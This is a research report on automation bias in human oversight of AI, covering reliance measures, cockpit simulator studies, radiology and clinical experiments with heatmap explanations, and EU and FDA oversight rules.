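# Do explanations that users can question and compare with their own judgement reduce automation bias in the oversight of AI?

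## Automation bias, interrogative explanations and how reliance is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It matters wherever a person is responsible for catching a machine's mistakes. For example, a radiologist reading a mammogram grades a finding as category 2, which means benign on the standard scale for breast imaging. The AI suggests category 4, which is suspicious enough for a biopsy. At least one of them is wrong, and the radiologist must decide whose reading goes into the report.

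If the AI is wrong and the radiologist gives way, the patient has a needless biopsy. Acting on wrong automated advice in this way is called a commission error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the software marks nothing on a scan and the radiologist overlooks a tumour. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, divides the errors in the same way in its guidance for software makers, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

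Over-reliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. An unmarked scan also counts as output, because it implies that there is nothing to see. Over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviours, and automation bias is one possible cause of them. A radiologist can also accept a wrong grade after careful checking because the case is hard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, attributes over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior, which complacency or automation bias may trigger. It attributes under-reliance to people's confidence in their own ability or a dislike of algorithmic advice.

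An overseer is the person responsible for accepting, correcting or stopping an AI system's output or action. The radiologist is one, and so is an engineer who approves code from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Much of the safety case for such models assumes that a competent person is overseeing them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice, partly because few organisations report incidents.

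### What an interrogative explanation is

The usual remedy for over-reliance is to have the AI explain its output. Most systems give a one-way explanation, which justifies the output without reference to the user's view or questions. The mammogram software, for example, might colour the pixels that most affected its grade. *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2025) cites an interviewee who worked on clinical software and summed up such explanations as "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The interviewee said doctors disliked this approach and wanted more discussion of the output itself.

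An interrogative explanation is built around questions and lets users probe an AI output and compare it with their own judgement. This report uses the term as a working label because researchers have mostly studied the ideas behind it separately and under other names. Fischer and colleagues describe several related approaches: interface steps that interrupt habitual thinking, systems that lay out evidence for and against a decision, explanations phrased as questions, and software that plays devil's advocate. Their own taxonomy adds a set of Socratic questions.

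A full interrogative explanation has four parts, which the mammogram example illustrates. First, the software contrasts its answer with the user's by explaining why it chose category 4 rather than the radiologist's 2, which fits the way people usually ask for reasons. Second, the radiologist records the 2 before seeing the 4. Third, questions can go in either direction. The radiologist might ask which change in the image would lower the grade, and the software might prompt the radiologist to say what made the edge of the mass look benign. Fourth, the software presents the evidence for and against each plausible grade, not only the one it chose.

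A designer can build any of these parts without the others, and each could fail for a different reason. A radiologist may record a first grade and then drop it as soon as the AI disagrees. A free exchange of questions may inform the user, or it may only make them more impressed with the AI. When an experiment tests several parts together, its result cannot show which part was responsible for it.

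### Counting who was right, and when

Asking people how much they rely on an AI is a poor substitute for observing their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with following the AI's recommendation (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that a person can trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, in which case their trust score doesn't show what happens when the system errs.

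Behavioural measures start from three facts about each decision: whether the user's first answer was right, whether the AI's output was right, and whether the final answer was right. The simplest measure ignores the first answer:

Over-reliance rate = wrong AI outputs accepted ÷ all wrong AI outputs

The under-reliance rate is its mirror image, right outputs rejected divided by all right outputs. Two further measures, which Raees and Papangelis credit to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, look only at cases where the user and the AI began on different sides and one of them was right:

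Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the user kept a right answer against wrong AI output ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. They exclude cases where the radiologist and the AI agree, because the AI's influence is unclear in those cases. If both say "benign" and both are wrong, the AI may not have contributed to the final error.

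An invented example shows how the measures can give different results. Readers label each of 100 scans "biopsy" or "no biopsy". Alone, they are right on 60, and the AI is right on 70. Readers see only the AI's advice in one design, and the same advice with an explanation in the other. When a reader's initial answer matches the AI's, the reader keeps it.

| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
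|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 40 | 40 |
| wrong | right | right | 12 | 24 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 18 | 6 |
| right | wrong | right | 15 | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 5 | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | 10 |

The measures follow from the counts:

| Measure | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
| Over-reliance rate | 15 ÷ 30 = 50% | 22 ÷ 30 = 73% |
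| RSR | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 | 8 ÷ 20 = 0.40 |
| RAIR | 12 ÷ 30 = 0.40 | 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80 |

The explanation raises the readers' accuracy above both their own unaided score and the AI's. But they now accept nearly three-quarters of the AI's mistakes, up from half. With the explanation, readers get 12 scans right that they would otherwise have got wrong, and 7 wrong that they would otherwise have got right, for a net gain of 5. It is therefore worth adopting if only average accuracy matters, but it makes the readers a worse safeguard against the AI's errors.

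Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how harmful each kind of error is and on the mix of cases. It does net harm if losing a right answer is more than 12/7, or about 1.7, times as harmful as failing to correct a wrong one. Suppose instead that the mix were reversed, so that the AI alone was right on 20 scans and the reader alone on 30, with RSR and RAIR unchanged. The explanation would then lower accuracy from 70.5 to 68. So the same design can raise accuracy with a strong AI and lower it with a weaker one, even if users behave identically.

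A study that reports only RSR also misses the errors that reader and AI share. On ten of the invented scans, both make the same mistake, and RSR excludes those scans. Readers with a perfect RSR of 1 would still accept ten of the AI's 30 wrong outputs, an over-reliance rate of 33%. These shared errors are serious for oversight because nothing on the screen signals a disagreement.

RAIR and RSR can also mislead when read separately. A reader who always follows the AI scores a perfect RAIR and an RSR of zero, and a reader who always ignores it scores the reverse, but neither is telling good advice from bad. A better sign of discernment is how much more often people switch towards right advice than towards wrong advice. In the example, readers without the explanation switched towards right advice 40% of the time and towards wrong advice 25% of the time. With the explanation, those rates rose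 to 80% and 60%, so the gap widened only from 15 points to 20. The explanation mostly made readers more willing to switch, whether the advice was right or wrong.

Real experiments have produced the same pattern. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the advice, while others could also question it through a chat interface, for instance by asking for the smallest change to the applicant's profile that would reverse the prediction. Average accuracy was 0.62 with advice alone and 0.67 with the chat interface, but the differences in accuracy across the study's five groups fell just short of statistical significance. RAIR rose from 0.35 to 0.60, while RSR dropped from 0.57 to 0.23. Each participant judged only ten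 applications, so an individual's RSR was based on at most three wrong outputs, and scores varied widely between people, but the difference in RSR was still statistically significant. This result casts doubt on the remedy, because participants using the chat interface had two parts of it, a first answer on record and questions to ask.

The trade-off also appears without a chat interface. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that listed the important features. They also lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% compared with no explanation. The size of the harm is quite uncertain because that range is wide, but every value in it is a decrease.

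A milder case comes from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that combines several kinds of data. Adding explanations in ordinary language improved overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the AI was wrong, however, participants correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations had no measurable effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Reporting only "improved appropriate reliance" would be accurate but close to useless for an overseer, who needs to know whether explanations help people catch the AI's errors.

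Computing RSR or RAIR requires the two-step procedure, in which users give their own answer before they see the AI's. Some form of this sequence was used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. But recording a first answer is also one of the four parts of an interrogative explanation, so even the comparison group in these experiments receives that part of the treatment. The results can therefore show what an explanation adds to a recorded judgement, but not how it affects people who see the AI's answer straight away, as many do at work.

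The participants in these studies were seldom overseers either. In 20 of the 22 experiments they were lay people or online crowd workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. The findings are therefore better evidence about how untrained people treat advice on unfamiliar tasks than about how an experienced radiologist does. The results are also hard to compare because the experiments used different measures: 16 reported accuracy, 13 an over-reliance measure and nine RSR.

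### Two rules that depend on the answer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system in a form that helps overseers stay alert to the risk that they will trust its output automatically or too much. The article explicitly mentions automation bias and emphasises systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies.

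The provision requires awareness of automation bias, but it does not set an over-reliance rate or prescribe a form of explanation. A provider could read it as requiring a warning in the manual, or an interface that demonstrably helps people catch errors. The invented readers above could be fully aware of automation bias and still accept 22 wrong outputs out of 30.

The Article 14 duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules from their general start date of 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly,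 although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard for high-risk systems as finished, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. Evidence about explanations could therefore still influence what compliance with Article 14 involves.

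US law is more specific about explanations. It exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device if the software meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA explains how makers can meet this criterion in its current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. The software or its labelling should state the software's purpose and the inputs it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. The output should include the patient information relevant to the recommendation and identify any missing or unexpected data.

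The guidance is not binding, and makers may meet the criterion in other ways, but a good one-way explanation would satisfy everything on the list. The list does not include having the clinician commit to an answer first, or having the software compare its recommendation with that answer. Another criterion, that software should offer options rather than a specific directive, gives some support to the case for rival answers. But the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency adds that some developers may need usability testing to show that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation. An over-reliance rate would be a natural measure in such a test.

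The radiologist's software could not qualify for this exemption however well it explained its output, because any program that analyses a medical image fails the first of the four criteria and remains a regulated device. The FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions. It argues that automation bias grows when a situation calls for immediate action, because the user has too little time to consider other information.

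## What cockpit experiments found about why people follow automation

Aviation researchers began to study automation bias in the early 1990s, when airliners already had computers that monitored engines, planned routes and recommended actions. Cockpits also kept their ordinary gauges, so researchers using a simulator could make the computer give wrong information while the gauges stayed correct, and see which the pilot acted on.

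In *Electronic Checklists*, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) simulated an engine emergency in which an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical analysis of this research, reports that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

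*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a later experiment in which professional pilots of highly automated aircraft flew simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials on a route from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The screen that reports engine trouble gave a false fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators that could confirm a fire.

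On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that such a message would not be enough on its own to establish a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine idling. Their answers count against defending the decision to shut down the engine as caution, on the grounds that ignoring a real fire is far worse than losing a healthy engine. Many also remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown. The researchers called this "phantom memory" and saw it again when they tested two-person crews. Jovchevski and colleagues note that the more experienced pilots in the 1998 study were more prone to omission errors.

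### The same events with and without an aid

People also miss things when they work without a computer, so a missed event does not by itself show automation bias. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka addressed this problem by giving 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

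| Events | Average right without the aid | Average right with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

The figure of 6.0 is the total minus the other rows. The aid raised the students' overall score by five events, but on the twelve events where it failed, their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to less than half. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, its benefit would disappear once it failed on about a fifth of events.

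On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. When Skitka asked them afterwards, they estimated that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, while the true figure was 94%. They had still followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the same screen showed that these were wrong.

### Advice that comes early, and advice that says what to do

The timing of advice also matters. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave each of 30 airline pilots one of three versions of a tool for rerouting flights. In one version, pilots sketched routes and the computer worked out the consequences. In another, they could also set constraints and ask the computer for a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as the problem arose.

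The researchers were concerned about what they called brittleness. A planning program has an incomplete model of the world, so it can fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. For example, a program that treats the weather forecast as certain might send an aircraft through a gap between storms that could close. When the computer's route was poor, pilots who saw it at the start explored fewer alternatives and were more likely to accept it, even though the tool let them examine other routes.

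Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, varied the content of the advice pilots received about ice on their aircraft. Ice can form on the wing or the tail, and the location is critical because a pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and from a tail stall by raising it. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, another had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the third had a command display that showed what to do.

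Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. Unlike a command, a diagnosis leaves pilots to work out the response, and in doing so they may notice that the aircraft is not behaving as the diagnosis implies.

### Four explanations of the same error

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may have stopped watching the engine gauges because a computer monitors them. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) link automation bias to complacency, which is poorer detection of malfunctions under automation than under manual control, and explain both mainly through attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the one the machine handles. While the machine works, this causes no problems, which seems to justify checking even less. If the machine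 then fails silently, the person misses the problem and makes an omission error. If it gives a wrong instruction, the person lacks the information that would expose the mistake and follows the instruction, making a commission error. Noticing a failure can interrupt this cycle.

Competition between tasks can make automation bias worse, but it cannot be the whole cause. If the aid had freed Skitka's students to concentrate on the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it did not improve significantly. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as reading a heart trace.

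Pilots may also follow automation to save effort. The pilot knows that the gauges are available but treats the message as a good enough substitute. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues included this in their definition of automation bias, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Bengio and colleagues report a more recent randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

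The same experiment supports a third explanation, that people treat the machine as an authority. Participants with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer of its errors. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, most people initially expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Telling participants why the aid might make mistakes then increased their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

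Finally, the pilot may feel that detecting fires is the computer's job. Among Skitka's students, those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and more commission errors (r = 0.66). Those who believed the aid made their responses more accurate also made more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.59). However, the students answered these questions after the task, so some may have been rationalising what they had done.

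### What reduced the errors

Skitka tested several remedies together on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the second student helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Some students were told that they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A third group was told to check every instruction and was also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the screen showed the word "Verify" with each instruction.

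Neither the second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. Students who had to check followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong instructions, not significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by those who could choose whether to check. Only the training about the errors themselves worked. It reduced the average to 2.59, which is still 43% of the wrong instructions, and it had no effect on omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people a definite moment to remember the training, whereas they get no such cue when the automation fails to alert them to a problem.

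The paired arrangement failed, which casts doubt on any plan that relies on adding another reviewer. Two people who watch the same aid can each leave the checking to the other, or both leave it to the aid. But the co-pilots had sums to do as well, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from a second person with no other work.

The evidence on accountability is more mixed. In the 1998 pilot study, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had also linked a sense of accountability to better results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). These links are weak evidence that making pilots accountable would reduce automation bias, because conscientious pilots may both feel more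 accountable and check more.

The better evidence comes from a study of students by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), *Accountability and Automation Bias*, which held them accountable for different parts of the task. Accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both kinds of error, while accountability for speed or tracking did not. People seem to put their effort where they expect to be judged. An organisation that judges overseers on how many outputs they clear in an hour should therefore not expect accountability to make them check more carefully.

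People check an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail than after only being warned that it could. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might. Those who had seen the errors later checked more of the relevant readings, but still not all the ones they needed to. Bengio and colleagues mention a workplace version, "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too heavily on AI.

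### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults the available evidence. In strong automation bias, the person sees it and follows the machine anyway. A pilot who shuts down the engine without checking the gauges shows the weak form, and one who reads normal gauges and still shuts it down shows the strong form. Both forms require evidence that a competent person could reasonably have found and understood, so an error has another cause if the workload made checking impossible.

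Skitka had similarly asked in the 1990s whether people who follow wrong instructions fail to look at other evidence or look at it and discount it. She gave students written scenarios in which they could not miss the conflict between sources. In one, a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The scenario gave the reliability of each source, such as 80% for the computer and 90% for the gauges, and students chose which engine to shut down. Other students made similar choices about an overheating car or a nuclear reactor.

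On a scale from +1 (always follow the computer) to −1 (always follow the gauges), the averages were 0.01 for the aircraft, −0.01 for the car and 0.04 for the reactor. With both sources in plain view, students as a group had no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors come mainly from failing to look. In the aircraft scenario, though, the most common scores were +0.33 and −0.33, so students who leaned towards the computer offset those who leaned towards the gauges.

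Students also showed a bias towards action. When one source indicated that the reactor should be shut down and the other that it should be left on, they tended to follow the one indicating a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when the computer indicated the shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. The false fire warning also called for action while the gauges implied that none was needed, so some of the pilots' apparent obedience to the computer may have been a preference for taking action.

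More recent experiments suggest that strong automation bias does exist. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own view and adopted the AI's. This improved 29 estimates and worsened 38 that had originally been correct. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged that their partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

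Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on the system's actual competence, regardless of the user's confidence. This is their reply to the objection that people who doubt their own judgement may be right to follow a good system. In their example, a loan officer is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income and defers to an AI that rates the applicant as high-risk, despite knowing that the AI's data contain few people with such incomes. Deferring is a mistake in this case, however unsure the officer feels.

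That reply works for the loan officer, who has a specific reason to distrust the output. It is less convincing for the pathologists, because a wrong outcome alone does not show that the decision was biased. If an AI is right in 80% of its disagreements with an expert, always deferring to it is a sensible policy, even though the expert will give up a right answer in one disagreement out of five. The pathologists' 38 losses against 29 gains look worse than that, but the balance depends on how often the AI in the experiment was wrong and what the experts could have known about it.

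Skitka's students may have weighed the evidence well because the scenarios included how reliable each source was. Players in the trust game didn't have this information and may have relied on the label "AI" instead. Overseers are usually more like the players, since nobody can tell them how reliable a model is on the case in front of them.

Researchers can also find it difficult to tell which form of bias caused an error. Because of phantom memory, pilots who never checked may sincerely report that they did, so researchers need records of what people looked at. Even those records may not be enough to identify the cause. Parasuraman and Manzey describe process-control experiments in which some participants opened the readings that contradicted the aid but still followed the aid. They may have discounted the readings, or looked at them without taking them in.

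A tool for questioning an AI can reduce weak automation bias only if people use it. The students in Skitka's experiment could have caught the wrong instruction by glancing at a gauge they knew was accurate, but most of the time they followed the instruction anyway. Opening a chat panel and thinking of a question takes more effort. The scenario results are a reason to show the contrary evidence on the screen before anyone asks for it.

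To reduce strong automation bias, the tool has to change how people weigh evidence they already have. The loan officer, for example, would need an answer that explained how the gap in the AI's data affects this applicant. An answer that only restated the case for the high-risk rating would increase the AI's influence. Something like this may have happened in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where the chat interface made participants more likely to abandon correct answers.

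## What clinicians do with AI advice that comes with a one-way explanation

Wrong AI output strongly sways clinicians, even though they know far more about their task than Skitka's students did and the evidence against the output is often in the image they are examining. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a one-way explanation helps. The explanation is usually a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI.

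### How often radiologists follow a wrong grade

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The suggested grades were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
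|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures set an upper limit on over-reliance, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong grade gets the case wrong. The least experienced radiologists accepted at most 80% of the wrong suggestions, and the most experienced at most 55%. The true rates could be lower, because the radiologists may have made some of the errors on their own.

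The 60-point gap in the top row compares accuracy with wrong advice to accuracy with right advice, so it presumably includes both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit of right advice over working unaided. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest, part of the gap also reflects their difficulty.

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the system was simulated. A deployed system would also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer patients would be harmed, but radiologists might accept a larger share of the remaining errors. The trainees in the process-control experiment checked more after seeing their aid fail, whereas Dratsch's radiologists started with ten correct suggestions in a row.

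These radiologists already had a one-way explanation available, a heatmap that they could turn off. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, shows it in screenshots of the interface. The experiment did not isolate the heatmap's effect, but having it available did not prevent the errors.

Experience gave more complete protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall). On some scans the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for the very experienced ones. Each group had only a few readers,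 so one unusually cautious or trusting reader could have changed the result considerably.

### Cancers that the AI does not mark

In both of those experiments, readers could see the error on the screen and question it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked.

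On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so the share they overlooked roughly doubled. Long experience did not prevent these omission errors. The result recalls the 1998 study of pilots, in which the more experienced pilots made more omission errors. But with ten readers, most of them experienced, this study cannot show whether novices would have done better or worse.

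The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. For cancers the AI had missed, readers' gaze settled on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) interprets this as reduced search effort, which would be weak automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it. But the rate fell by only about 6%, a small change compared with the large loss of sensitivity. The rate is also an average over the whole reading, so it cannot show whether a reader looked at the tumour and dismissed it, which would be strong automation bias.

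But with AI, the readers made fewer false alarms on the healthy cases that it had wrongly marked. Their median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, includes an example that may help explain this. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly picked out a region on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

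Both changes would also be expected if the readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a similar pattern in an earlier Swedish experiment. Half of its cases were cancers, and the AI round again came six weeks after the unaided one. With AI, sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% while specificity rose from 67% to 86%. An AI set up for ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, may make readers less willing to recall on every case. But Taib and colleagues found that the readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, which suggests that a general reluctance to recall is not the whole explanation.

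The same habits of attention can help when the AI is right. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI support, they detected cancer more accurately and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This is efficient if the AI has marked the tumour, but if the AI has missed it, radiologists spend less time looking at the area that contains it.

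Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reported both actively checking the AI's output and deferring to it. When they changed a grade after seeing the output, their reasons were divided fairly evenly between having overlooked something the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

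One-way explanations are poorly suited to preventing omission errors, in which a clinician misses something that the AI failed to flag. Software that explains only the regions it marks gives no explanation when it marks none. Experiments on explanations have therefore mostly tested the easier problem, in which the AI shows the clinician a wrong answer.

### Explanations that did not protect clinicians

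In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice that a model is flawed. They randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI advice with or without heatmaps. The participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

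Each participant saw three cases with a standard model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Without AI, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
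| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, about a fifth, and the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so heatmaps may still be of some use, but they are very unlikely to protect fully against the biased model.

This result is discouraging because the heatmaps did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A clinician could have noticed that a model diagnosing pneumonia was relying on the collarbones. But it takes more steps to reject the advice from there than to reject a fire warning when a gauge shows the engine is normal. The heatmap is evidence about the model, not the patient, so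 the clinician has to know what the colours mean, realise that the model is estimating age, and conclude that its output is weak evidence about this patient's lungs. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

In a multicentre experiment in 2022, researchers compared two kinds of explanation among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was wrong for two. Some physicians saw a local explanation, which put boxes on the X-ray around the features the suggested diagnosis was based on, and others saw a global explanation, which placed the X-ray beside a typical example of that diagnosis.

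When the AI's advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, a difference that chance could easily explain. Since each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, the experiment could have missed a real difference between the explanations. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better or worse than none.

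Its design settles one doubt about the mammogram results, which is whether the cases with wrong advice were simply harder. Each X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. For an X-ray showing a collapsed right lung, 153 of 158 physicians gave the right diagnosis when the AI correctly identified it, but only 15 of 57 did when the AI suggested pneumonia.

Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with local explanations and 23 seconds on advice with global ones. They were also quicker to follow advice that had a local explanation, whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers called "reliance without verification". Yet the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful the physicians found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

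The screen also showed the AI's confidence in its answer, a safeguard that Dratsch suggests in RSNA's account of the mammogram experiment. But the researchers had chosen these figures at random, between 65% and 94%, so high confidence didn't indicate that the advice was correct. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a reliable confidence score would work.

### The experiment in which heatmaps halved the errors

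The radiologist Filippo Pesapane led a study in Milan that found a much larger benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026), a detailed news report, describes how six breast radiologists read the same 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI grades, and then with AI grades and heatmaps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's grades by one category without telling the radiologists.

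On half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the AI's grade before deciding. They followed the AI's wrong grade in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. On the other half, they gave their own grade before seeing the AI's. The rate at which they wrongly revised a correct first reading was 33.9% without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

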